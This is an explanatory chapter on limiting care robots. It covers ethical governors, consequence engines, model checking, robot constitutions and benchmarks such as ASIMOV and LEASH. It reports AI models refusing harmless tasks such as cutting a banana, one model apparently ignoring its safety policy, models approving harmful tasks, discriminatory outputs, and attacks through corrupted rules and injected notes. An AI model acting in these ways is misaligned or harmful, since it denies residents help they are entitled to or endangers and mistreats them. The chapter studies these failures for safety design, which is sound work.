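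Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati later put the governor on a humanoid robot and showed videos of it to people aged 60 or older, according to *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim's web page about the project. Torres (2017), in *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*, reports that the nine participants liked the emphasis on safety but disliked the robot's commanding tone. One said they would smack a robot that told them to calm down. Participants also asked whether both people would have consented to the robot's presence. Nine people watching videos can't show whether the robot helps patients, but they found a fault that remained after the expert's review.

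### A governor that judges descriptions

A rule covers only the situations its author thought of, so some engineers train a governor on examples instead. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes one built for robot arms. The governor is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a neural network, which learns from examples, with an explicit rule.

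The governor takes in a written description of a task. DistilBERT, a small language model, then estimates how likely the task is to be morally unacceptable. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut had trained it on the ETHICS commonsense dataset, a collection of short descriptions of actions with labels for acceptable and unacceptable. The governor turns the estimate into a risk score:

R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2V

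Here p is the probability that the task is unacceptable, m is the probability of the more likely label, and V is the variance of the two probabilities, which measures how far apart they are. If R is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

A task to which the model assigns a 90% chance of being unacceptable scores about 0.6, and one with a 10% chance scores a little over 0.1. At 50% the score is 0.4, so a designer who set the threshold at 0.5 would let the arm go ahead with a task that was as likely to be wrong as right. Choosing this seemingly technical setting means deciding how much risk of wrongdoing to accept. Oddly, the last term in the formula, V, is largest when the model's prediction is most certain, so it adds a little risk even when the model predicts with certainty that a task is harmless.

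Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut tested the model on 2,782 descriptions, and it labelled about 73% of them correctly. It rejected 324 acceptable actions and accepted 419 unacceptable ones, about a third of all the unacceptable actions in the test. They describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, but a conservative filter would wrongly reject more actions than it wrongly accepted. During training, the model's error on the training examples fell while its error on new ones roughly tripled, which suggests that it was memorising the training examples.

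They also ran the governor on simulated tasks for a robot arm, and it consistently gave higher scores to tasks that could physically hurt someone. But it scores only the text of the description, so "put the tray on the table" gets the same score whether or not a child's hand is on the table. They leave such hazards to the robot's ordinary safety systems. For the medicine robot, "remind the resident to take her tablet" would get the same low score the first time and the tenth, so the governor would never flag nagging unless someone added the number of reminders to the description.

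A larger and newer language model would probably make fewer mistakes, especially if it had a written constitution to apply. Someone would still have to choose the threshold and decide what the robot does when it stops. Stopping in a position that is safe for an arm holding a knife may not help a resident who is waiting for her painkiller.

### Simulating the consequences

A robot can also predict the results of each possible action and compare them. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that does this with a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot and its surroundings while the robot moves.

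They used small wheeled robots in an arena with a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, in the floor. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for a human and could not detect the hole. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves for A, looking ten seconds ahead each time, and predicted where A and H would end up. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could fit about 300 seconds of simulation into each half second.

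The engine then needs a rating for each result. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this by rating the results of four moves on a danger scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to H | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | A is safe, but H falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | A and H collide before H reaches the hole |
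| Stand still | 0 | 10 | A is safe, but H falls into the hole |

If H is equally safe whatever A does, A picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move with the least danger to H. In this example it moves ahead and to the right, at some risk to itself.

On its own, robot A avoided the hole every time. When one H, a robot standing in for a human, was in danger, A left its route every time to block it, and H turned aside to avoid a collision. Winfield and colleagues then added a second H, so that two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. It saved neither in the other 14 or so runs, and in one of these it tried to rescue both at once and reached them too late.

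The rescues that did happen depended on chance. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at the same moment, so A sometimes detected one danger first and went to that robot. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but decided not to because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering.

Leaving a robot without a rule for choosing whom to help is reasonable in a laboratory, but it would be a mistake in a care home. If two residents are in equal danger and nothing relevant distinguishes them, even an arbitrary rule such as "help the one on the left" saves more people than hesitating. The designer needs ethical advice mainly when the residents differ, for instance because one is frailer or has asked not to be helped.

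Winfield and colleagues supplied the rest of the moral content through the danger scale and the rule that puts H first. A collision rates 4 on their scale. That rating may suit a healthy adult, but the same collision could break a frail resident's hip.

The method also fails when the predictions are wrong. A predicted that H would keep moving in a straight line, and could correct small errors by running a new simulation every half second. An overhead camera system supplied everyone's position, and the researchers had programmed the hole into the simulator, so A couldn't have responded to a change in its surroundings.

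This kind of consequence engine is better suited to keeping the robot from knocking the resident over than to handling her refusals of medicine, which are much harder to simulate. The engine would have to predict whether a third reminder would lead her to take the tablet, lose her temper or stop talking to the robot. If it rated only dangers to her health, A's rule would make the robot keep pressing her until she took the tablet, because that is nearly always the least dangerous outcome for her.

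Other systems can account for more than physical danger. Nallur describes HERA, in which designers write several ethical theories as logical formulas and apply them to the same diagram of actions and their effects. This lets designers compare what the theories permit without choosing one first. But people have to draw the diagram beforehand, and the software cannot revise it when circumstances change.

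### Weighing duties with a learned principle

The Andersons include the patient's freedom in the calculation from the start. They follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties and that each one applies unless a stronger duty overrides it. This leaves open which duty is stronger in a given case. The Andersons call this the decision principle problem in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* and describe a solution based on the work of John Rawls. They generalise from intuitions about particular cases to a principle, test it on further cases, and repeat this until it agrees with intuition.

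Their program MedEthEx automates part of this. When a patient refuses a recommended treatment, it chooses between accepting the refusal and trying to change the patient's mind. It learned from already judged cases through inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples.

Suppose one patient refuses an antibiotic because she doesn't understand that her infection could kill her, and the right answer is to try again. Another understands her illness and refuses a treatment that would help her only a little, and the right answer is to accept. The rule "always try again" fits only the first case, so the program adds conditions until the rule fits both. For example, it might require that the patient's decision not be fully autonomous. The principle that MedEthEx learned from its own training cases includes this condition, so under it a health-care worker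 should accept a clear-headed patient's refusal.

The program gives its advice and reasons to a nurse, who can ignore them. Nallur notes that the Andersons built it as a proof of concept and never tested it with users in a real setting.

In Nallur's account of a case like the antibiotic one, the program gives less weight to the patient's autonomy because she may not foresee the consequences of refusing. Someone has to make that judgement before the principle can apply, and it largely determines the program's advice. If a nurse thinks that anyone who refuses a life-saving drug must have misunderstood, the program will always advise trying again.

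The training cases matter as much. Anderson and Anderson (2007) warn in *Machine Ethics* that making ethical decisions every day doesn't make people experts in ethics, and they want AI researchers to respect ethicists' expertise. But different ethicists might choose other cases or judge the same ones differently, and the program would then learn a different principle. Because there is no agreed moral theory, Chen, Arkin and colleagues draw their robot's cases from several ethical frameworks in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*. This avoids committing the robot to one theory, though someone still has to select the cases.

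### The medicine calculation, hour by hour

EthEl, the Andersons' system for the medicine robot, uses the figures for harm and benefit that the physician enters for each drug. As the hours pass, the case for reminding the resident and the case for telling someone else both get stronger.

A simplified example illustrates the method. It uses the same kinds of input as EthEl, but the scale and thresholds are invented. Let 0 mean no harm, 1 some harm and 2 considerable harm, and suppose that harm builds up steadily:

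harm so far = greatest harm × hours since the dose was due ÷ hours until the greatest harm

The resident's heart tablet is due at 8:00. The physician enters a maximum harm of 2, which would be reached after eight hours, so the harm rises by 0.25 an hour. Suppose a harm of 0.5 justifies a reminder, and a report requires 1 because it intrudes more on her freedom and privacy. The robot checks once an hour.

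| Time | Harm so far | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0 | Offers the tablet, which she refuses |
| 9:00 | 0.25 | Waits |
| 10:00 | 0.5 | Reminds her, and she refuses again |
| 11:00 | 0.75 | Reminds her again, with the same result |
| 12:00 | 1 | Reports the refusal to the nurse |

If the physician had entered four hours instead of eight, the nurse would have received the report at 10:00. With 24 hours, she would have received it at 20:00. The same principle applies each time, so a hurried guess at this one number can move the report by ten hours.

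For a vitamin pill, the physician might enter no harm and a maximum lost benefit of 1, reached after 12 hours. Suppose the robot needs a lost benefit of 1 to remind her and 2 to report her, in line with the Andersons' idea that only a severe loss of benefit justifies overriding a patient. It would then remind her at 20:00 and never report her. Weighing duties this way lets the robot leave her alone for longer when less is at stake. The four-question tree could do this only if someone wrote a separate timetable for each drug.

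However, the calculation determines when a reminder is justified but not how often to repeat it. A robot that checked every minute would remind her 120 times between 10:00 and noon, unless each reminder counted as a greater intrusion than the last or the home set a maximum. The calculation also leaves out her reasons for refusing. If the tablet makes her dizzy, the calculated harm from missing it still rises by 0.25 an hour, and the robot still reminds her at 10:00.

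### What a mathematical proof can establish

A designer can test the robot a hundred times and still miss the one sequence of events in which it fails to call the nurse. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a stated requirement. In 2016, the computer scientists Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues applied a form of it called model checking to the ethical choices of an autonomous aircraft.

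Nallur explains that the researchers first made a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. A program then verified that any plan the aircraft selected would violate no ethical concerns, or as few as possible if some violation was unavoidable. According to Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, researchers have also used this method, called model checking, on machines with consequence engines.

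A model of the medicine robot could be very small. It might record whether the drug is high-risk, whether the resident has taken it, refused it or not yet answered, how many reminders she has had (zero to three), and whether the nurse knows. That makes 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48 possible states. The model checker follows every path through these states that the robot's program allows and checks whether any of them breaks a requirement, such as "the nurse always hears about a refused high-risk drug."

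If the designer put the last two questions of the decision tree in the wrong order, the robot would check the number of reminders before it checked the drug. After two reminders, it would leave the resident alone even if she had refused her heart tablet. A tester who tried only first refusals would miss this mistake. The model checker would find it and print the sequence of steps that leads to it.

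The proof applies only to the model, where "refused" always means that the resident refused. If the robot mishears "not now" as "no", it will report a refusal that never happened, even though it followed its verified rules perfectly. A proof also doesn't show that the rules are right. A designer could prove that the robot sends every refusal to the resident's daughter within ten seconds, even if it shouldn't. People therefore have to test the sensors separately, and they have to decide whether the rules are right before proving that the robot follows them.

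Nallur adds that the aircraft method assumes a single context that the designers have foreseen and a single applicable plan. This makes it unsuitable for places where conditions change freely, such as a busy dayroom. It may still suit the part of the robot that enforces a few strict limits.

This is a good reason to keep that part simple. A program can check all 48 states, but nobody can check every sentence that a language model might receive. The designer can combine the two by placing a small, verified governor after the complicated software. The governor then blocks a third reminder to the resident even if the language model recommends one.

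### Turning a helpful robot against its user

Even a well-made limit protects the resident only as long as nobody changes it. Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst programmed a Nao robot to follow a version of Asimov's laws, and Nallur observes that a small typing error in such code could reverse the robot's priorities. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield deliberately made changes of this kind.

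They based the experiment on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two buttons on the floor replaced the cups. One Nao robot played the human, who didn't know which button was correct, and a second Nao played the assistant, which did. About once a second, the assistant used the first robot's direction to work out which button that robot was heading for. It then predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, and pointing to either button.

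It scored each result by how far the player and the assistant would end up from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres. A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. A single line of code determined whose score the assistant tried to raise.

| Version | Value of an action | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
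| Helpful | The player's score | Pointed to the correct button when the player was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the player was doing, and could block the player's way |
| Aggressive | Minus the player's score | Pointed to the wrong button when the player was heading for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing |

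The experiment showed that the harmful versions needed no new abilities. Vanderelst and Winfield call this "hardly surprising", since a robot needs the same predictions to help someone as to harm her. For example, a medicine robot that has learned which words persuade a resident to take her tablets could use them to persuade her to renew a subscription. The experiment doesn't measure how easily the assistant could fool a person, because the player was a robot that always followed the assistant's pointing.

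Vanderelst and Winfield worry about three groups of people who might change the code or settings. They see no technical protection against a dishonest manufacturer building in subtle behaviour that exploits users, though the company would risk its reputation if anyone found out. Users or support engineers could choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. Hackers could change the rules in a whole fleet of robots at once, which Vanderelst and Winfield consider the most serious risk.

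They would address the second risk by having no adjustable ethics settings. In a care home this would go too far, because a resident could no longer choose when the robot reminds her, or ask for one reminder instead of two. The designer can protect her without removing that choice by separating the settings from the code that interprets them. The resident may choose zero, one or two reminders, and the software rejects any other number. The manager may choose how soon the nurse hears about a missed heart tablet, within a range the prescriber has approved. Neither of them, nor the repair engineer, should be able to edit the code that determines whose welfare counts.

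The same principle applies to switching the limits off. Sharkey reports that the philosopher Andreas Matthias objected that Arkin's military governor should be called an ethical adviser, because the military could override it when they considered the need great enough. A care home's reminder limit is likewise only advisory if the manager can turn it off on a busy night.

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest protecting the rules from hackers by encrypting them or having the robot check them with a secure server. If the check fails, the robot would keep working without its explicit ethics. This makes sense for the shell-game assistant, which would merely stop helping, but it would be dangerous for a robot with a governor, because turning off the governor removes the robot's limits. A medicine robot that fails the check should stop its round and leave the tablets to the nurse.

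Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that even these measures would stop a determined attacker. They conclude that it may be unwise to put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all, partly because a few easily attacked rules would then control the robot's behaviour. But simple robots have the same weakness, since an attacker can change "two reminders" to "two hundred" in a decision tree by editing one line.

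The harm an attacker can do depends more on what the robot can do than on whether it weighs duties or follows a decision tree. The most reliable limits are therefore those that don't depend on its software. For example, a robot without arms can't hold a resident down, even if someone changes its code.

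## Limiting robots that run on language models

A robot with arms and a language model can attempt almost anything someone asks for in words. Its designer can't write a decision tree that covers every request, so the limits have to be set another way.

### From a spoken request to a movement

People could ask early systems for anything, but the robot could only carry out actions from a fixed list. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes SayCan, a method in which engineers give the robot a set of actions with short descriptions, such as "find an apple". A language model estimates how likely each action is to be a useful next step. The software multiplies this estimate by the robot's chance of completing the action and picks the action with the highest score. Suppose the model gives "go to the nurse" 0.5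 and "fetch water" 0.4, but the robot completes the first 60% of the time and the second 90%. The scores are 0.30 and 0.36, so the robot fetches water.

Newer systems divide the work between two models. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe Google's version, released in July 2026. If a resident said, "Bring me my tablets, but leave out the white one, it makes me dizzy," a robot of this kind would work roughly as follows:

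1. Microphones and cameras send sound and video to a reasoning model, which interprets what she wants and what is in the room.
2. The reasoning model plans the steps: go to the cabinet, find her box, take out everything except the white tablet, and bring the rest.
3. For each step it calls a tool, such as navigation software, a web search or a second model that controls the robot's body.
4. The second model, called a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a short instruction into commands for the motors.
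5. The reasoning model watches the video to judge whether the step worked, then continues, tries again or changes the plan.

In step 2, the robot accepted her refusal of the white tablet. It made this moral decision while planning an errand, and nobody had written a rule about it.

Designers cannot list in advance every request that a robot running on a language model might receive. A robot with only ten actions could combine them into 100,000 five-step plans, and whether a plan is acceptable also depends on who is asking and which objects are in front of the robot. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concludes that no training process will cover every situation such a robot may meet.

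### Four places to put a limit

A designer can limit the robot through the model's training, written instructions, a check on its plans, and hard bounds on movement and force.

Training changes what the model tends to do. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, trained a Google model on 200 pictures, each paired with a limit such as a maximum weight. The model first learned from worked examples that listed every object and marked whether it met the limit. The researchers then penalised it for pointing at forbidden objects. Afterwards it broke such limits less often than any of the major models they compared it with. But nobody can tell what a trained model will do by inspecting it, and a care home can't retrain one when a resident changes her mind.

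Written instructions are easier to change. A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that the designer or operator adds to the start of every request. The model is supposed to apply these rules, but it may apply them incorrectly or not at all.

A check on the plan works like an ethical governor, except that the checker is often a second language model. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) propose a separate "safety brain" that would hold the constitution and block commands that violate it. They didn't build the whole system, but they tested the idea on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked a model into issuing a dangerous command. A second model with no constitution and no special prompting judged five of the seven commands correctly. It judged all seven correctly when given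 certain constitutions, but also when given no constitution and told to reason step by step and treat the situation as real. The test is therefore stronger evidence for using a second model than for giving it a constitution.

Hard bounds apply whatever the language model produces. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists limits on force and pressure and a safety-rated stop among the main methods for robots that work beside people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends combining its motor-control model with low-level controllers of this kind and with a reasoning model. Google's models can also detect people nearby and stop work, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A care home therefore needs a stop that doesn't depend on a language model. Hard bounds can keep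 the robot from crushing a resident's wrist, but they don't limit what it says, so it could still tell her daughter about the white tablet.

### How Google DeepMind tested robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues wanted to know whether written rules bring a model's judgement closer to people's. They needed thousands of dangerous situations, which nobody could safely stage, so they had AI models generate them.

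The researchers began with ordinary pictures that robots and people had recorded while doing chores. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then invented several settings for the picture and, for each one, wrote desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions, along with rules against the undesirable ones. The setting matters because a demolition robot may have good reason to pick up a chainsaw, while a robot butler clearing the table does not.

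The researchers based a second set of cases on American hospital reports of injuries. In one, someone slicing carrots forgets to use the guard on the slicer. A third set contains dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. People then supplied 1,140 labels for part of the test set. The whole collection is called the ASIMOV benchmark.

The alignment rate is the percentage of instructions on which the model's yes-or-no answer matches the human label. The researchers asked the model whether each instruction violated its constitution or, if it had none, whether the instruction was undesirable. Guessing would score about 50%.

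They also ran every test in an "adversary" mode, to imitate a model that someone had corrupted. In this mode they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still to follow its constitution strictly. Their headline figures average the two modes. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
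| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles from the AI company Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

On average, the best generated constitution scored higher than the human-written ones and much higher than using none. But most of its advantage over using none came from adversary mode. In normal mode, it gained only about four percentage points, and the 32 unamended rules did worse than no rules. Even that four-point gain may overstate the constitution's benefit, since the researchers note that the question they asked without a constitution was vaguer.

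Specific rules remained more effective than general ones when the researchers corrupted the model. A two-line constitution about what a good person would do, amended once, scored 88.8% in normal mode but 61.3% in adversary mode, because it relies on the model's idea of "good". A rule against leaving a fenced area doesn't have this weakness. On the hospital cases alone, six generated rules raised Gemini's score from 89.7% to 94.7%, which roughly halved its errors.

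### Automatic amendment

Rules often fail in cases their writers didn't foresee. To find such cases, Sermanet and colleagues had a language model invent a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result and then amend the rule to handle it. The model repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For example, a robot surgeon that took Asimov's first law literally could never operate, because it would have to cut the patient. The amended law lets it minimise harm instead.

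Five rounds of amendment raised the average for the 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but also made the constitution more than ten times longer, at almost 34,000 characters. However, ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. The constitution with the highest average has about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before using it, but a care home manager is unlikely to read one that long.

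In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution refused to let someone cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. The objection to cutting the banana was clearly a mistake, but some people hold the moral view behind the objection to cutting the egg.

A constitution can also leave a moral decision open. One that Sermanet and colleagues generated includes a rule to communicate concerns to the appropriate personnel and another to respect people's privacy. Both rules apply when a resident refuses her vitamin pill. Unless another rule ranks them, the model has to choose between them, as it would if it had no constitution. The care home could add a sentence that ranks the two rules, but someone would have to decide which takes priority.

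### Twenty requests a day

A robot that gets 20 requests a day like those in the benchmark and judges 80% of them correctly would make four mistakes a day. If the mistakes are independent, it would have a day without any about once every 87 days. The 80.6% figure includes adversary mode, so the 86.7% from normal mode is a better guide to an ordinary day. At that rate, the robot would still average between two and three mistakes a day.

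The percentage also combines two kinds of mistake. Suppose 19 of the 20 requests are harmless, one is harmful, and the robot judges each type correctly 80% of the time. It will refuse nearly four harmless requests a day and carry out a harmful one about every five days. Refusing harmless requests would annoy residents, but carrying out a harmful one could injure them, so an operator should ask the designer for both error rates.

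Real requests may be easier than the benchmark's, because the researchers deliberately generated difficult cases, whereas most of a care robot's day might consist of fetching cups. A ward is harder in other ways, because the benchmark describes the setting in words, while a robot on a ward has to work out for itself who is speaking and whether that person is confused. The robot would also repeat its mistakes. If it wrongly classified bananas as fragile, it would refuse to cut one every time it was asked.

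The choice of test cases also limits what a score can show. When Jindal and colleagues built the next version of the benchmark, they dropped cases on which the human raters disagreed. This makes sense for a test of physical safety, where an ambiguous question measures little, but it tends to remove moral decisions. The people surveyed about Annie, the patient who refuses her medicine, disagreed about whether a robot may report her if the illness is mild. The benchmark would probably exclude such a question, so a robot could score 100% without showing that it handles such refusals well.

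### Discrimination and harmful orders

A robot can also treat residents unequally without endangering anyone. Azeem and colleagues tested for this in GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small model that runs on a local computer. They wrote unfinished sentences for a robot to complete, such as one about how far it should stand from a German person. They varied the description of the person, using dozens of terms for gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. For each version, they measured the probability that each model assigned to each possible answer.

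GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind, mute and paralysed people, and chose a sad or pitying face for them. Mistral 7B chose a disgusted face for Jews, Muslims, Christians and Iraqis. When GPT-3.5 had to pick someone to help cook dinner, it almost always preferred a non-disabled person to a disabled one, whatever the disability. It also expected a "gypsy" person's room to be dirty but not a "Romani" person's, although the two words can refer to the same people.

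Not every result disadvantaged a minority. For example, GPT-3.5 gave low rescue priority to white and able-bodied people.

These tests gave the models little information besides the label. Azeem and colleagues designed them this way to find out what would happen if designers allowed personal characteristics in the instructions. A designer can leave out labels irrelevant to the task, but a camera will still show a wheelchair. On a medicine round, a robot that assigns low trust to blind people might disregard a blind resident who tells it she has already taken her tablet.

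The researchers also gave language models 31 harmful tasks and asked them to rate whether each was acceptable, feasible or both. The tasks included taking away people's mobility aids, blackmail, and sorting visitors into criminals and non-criminals by their appearance. The last was one of four tasks that the researchers classed as impossible, since nobody can see whether a stranger is a criminal. A model failed if it approved even one harmful task or called even one impossible task feasible, and every model failed. The researchers compare this standard to grounding a new aircraft after a critical part fails in an early test.

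The standard is reasonable for tasks such as taking away a resident's walking frame. But it counts refusing a harmless task as safe, so a robot that refused everything would pass. The models also rated the tasks without controlling a robot, and all of them date from 2024 or earlier.

### What newer models do

Models improved quickly at recognising danger in written descriptions. Jindal and colleagues' benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, includes 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 pictures with stated limits on what a robot can safely handle. In the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. When asked to point to objects the robot could safely handle, models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They recognised risks less well in videos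 than in text. The smaller, faster models that robots often need generally did worse.

Those were the leading models of late 2025. In July 2026 Google introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the reasoning model's decisions while it directs a robot. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the test measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks a person for help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that passing this test doesn't establish what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site.

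*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for the model of that name, tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, such as healthcare, even though Google calls it its safest robotics model. A company that used it to run a medicine robot would probably break those conditions, so a care home should ask which model a robot uses and what the model's supplier permits.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about current models. The researchers had models control robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Some requests were harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others became dangerous during the task, for instance when a cat jumped into a laundry basket just as the robot was about to drop a dumbbell into it. Some tasks included a written note containing a harmful instruction for the robot, and others required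 the robot to remember an earlier warning. The researchers counted near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm.

Without extra safeguards, the models' rates of harm ranged from 9% of runs for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77% for Grok 4.7 on the physical arm. Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on a plate for someone who had just mentioned a pear allergy. In a simulation, Gemini 4 Argon put several pills into a cup for a user who could take only one.

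Zhu and colleagues then gave the models a written safety policy and added three checks. A second, faster model scored the safety of each request, each proposed action, and each release or pour just before it happened. The robot went ahead only if the score, from 0 to 1, was above a threshold.

With these safeguards, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation fell from 11.2% to zero over 276 runs. Gemini 4 Argon's rate fell only from 9.1% to 5.8%, partly because it sometimes appeared not to follow the policy. On the physical arm, Grok 4.7 still caused harm in 38% of its runs. Four other models caused none, but each had only 13 runs. A robot that causes harm in 20% of runs would complete 13 runs without harm about one time in 18.

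The safeguards added less than 2% to the time per task for two of the models, but they didn't solve the problem of excessive caution. On the physical arm, the same four models never safely completed either of two tasks near people, moving a cleaver around a hand and handing someone a small knife, and often they did not begin. Caution around knives is understandable, but a care robot that was also this cautious with cups and spoons would be of little use at mealtimes.

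Zhu and colleagues didn't test for discrimination, so their results can't show whether the biases seen in 2024 remain. In the audit against cultural norms, GPT-4o served celebrities before ordinary travellers, which is a reason to keep testing for such biases.

### Written rules and coded rules

Written rules and coded rules fail in different ways.

| | Written rules that a language model applies | Coded rules |
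|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any situation the model can understand, including a resident's reasons for refusing | Only situations that the programmer described and the robot can detect |
| Predictability | A small change of wording can change the result, as with "gypsy" and "Romani" | The same input and settings give the same result, and a program can check every case if there are few |
| Ease of inspection | Anyone can read the rules, but not how the model will apply them | Reading them usually takes a programmer, but they fully determine the output |
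| Ease of change | A manager can edit a sentence, though the effects may be hard to foresee | A programmer has to make the change and verify it again, but can trace its effects more easily |

Designers combine a language model with a coded governor because a care robot must handle many situations and keep a few limits that always hold. If a resident says her tablets make her sick, a language model can recognise this as a possible side effect and tell the nurse, which the four-question decision tree could not do. If her daughter tells the robot to keep reminding her until she gives in, the model might obey, but the governor's coded limit of two reminders would still hold. The logs from Zhu and colleagues' simulations also support using more than one kind of limit. The first check blocked about half of the harmful requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, following the written policy, refused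 the rest.

A coded limit works only if the code can detect what it is supposed to count. Code can easily count how often the robot uses its reminder function. But a robot that talks freely could also remind the resident by remarking at lunch that she always seems brighter after her tablet, and the code would not count that. To catch such remarks, the designer could have a second language model label anything about medicine before the robot says it, and have the code count the labels. If the second model misses one reminder in ten, the resident will sometimes hear an extra reminder, but the robot can no longer keep reminding her all afternoon.

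## When the robot should refuse, ask or hand over to a person

A robot that may not do something alone still has to respond to the person in front of it. Suppose a resident's son visits one evening, finds her restless, and tells the medicine robot to give her two sleeping tablets instead of one. The robot has five options:

- Comply, and give her both tablets.
- Ask for clarification, for instance whether the doctor has changed the dose.
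- Offer an alternative, such as the usual single tablet.
- Refuse and give the reason, which is that a visitor can't change a dose.
- Hand over, which means passing the decision to a person, here the nurse, before acting.

The robot can also combine these responses by refusing the second tablet, offering the usual one and calling the nurse. The right choice depends largely on what the robot doesn't know. Asking the son is pointless if nothing he could say would make the second tablet acceptable, but if the doctor may have changed the dose that afternoon, the nurse can check.

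### A rule for when to ask

Interrupting a nurse takes her away from somebody else. A robot that asked her about everything would save no work, but one that never asked would make mistakes that a short question could have prevented. A simple rule balances the two. The robot should ask if

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the robot's intended action is wrong, H is the harm if the action is wrong, and C is the burden of the interruption, measured on the same scale as H. The left side is the expected harm, meaning the average harm over many similar decisions.

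Suppose a mistake with a heart tablet has a harm of 50 and an interruption has a harm of 1. The robot should ask whenever its chance of error is above 1/50, or 2%. If the resident says she has already taken the tablet and the robot estimates a 5% chance that she is mistaken, the expected harm is 2.5, so it should ask the nurse. If the robot watched her take the tablet and puts the chance of error at 1%, the expected harm is 0.5, so it can carry on. For a vitamin pill with a harm of 2, the robot should ask only if the chance of error is above 50%.

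Robots have more reason to ask for clarification than many other machines. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, note that asking which of two cups someone wants is probably much less trouble than correcting a wrong physical action. In a telephone menu, guessing can be more efficient.

The rule works only if the nurse always knows the answer. If she would be wrong with probability q, asking lowers the chance of a mistake from p to q, so the robot should ask if (p − q) × H > C. With a temporary night nurse who would be wrong 4% of the time, the threshold for p rises from 2% to 6%. The resident may be the better person to ask about her own wishes.

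The threshold can also change during a shift. If the nurse is helping someone who has fallen, the harm from an interruption might be 5, and the robot should then ask only above 10%. A robot has adjustable autonomy if the range of decisions it makes alone can widen or narrow while it is in use. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, favour adjustable autonomy for AI agents in general. They take the idea that no single structure suits every task from organisation theory, and argue that the level of oversight should depend on the task and its uncertainty.

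A care home shouldn't let short staffing widen the robot's autonomy, so it should calculate C for a properly staffed shift. The home can also let the robot narrow its own autonomy when in doubt, but allow only a named person to widen that autonomy.

### Where the rule fails

Some harms have no agreed score. If the robot is unsure whether the resident wants her daughter to hear about a refusal, someone has to score the breach of privacy. The robot asks when the chance of error is above 20% if the score is 5, or above 1% if it is 100. Whoever picks the score is therefore making the moral decision about when the robot must ask. The rule also ignores who has the right to decide. A robot that is 99.9% sure a resident would agree to a bath must still ask her. The home should list the decisions that always go to a person, whatever the robot calculates.

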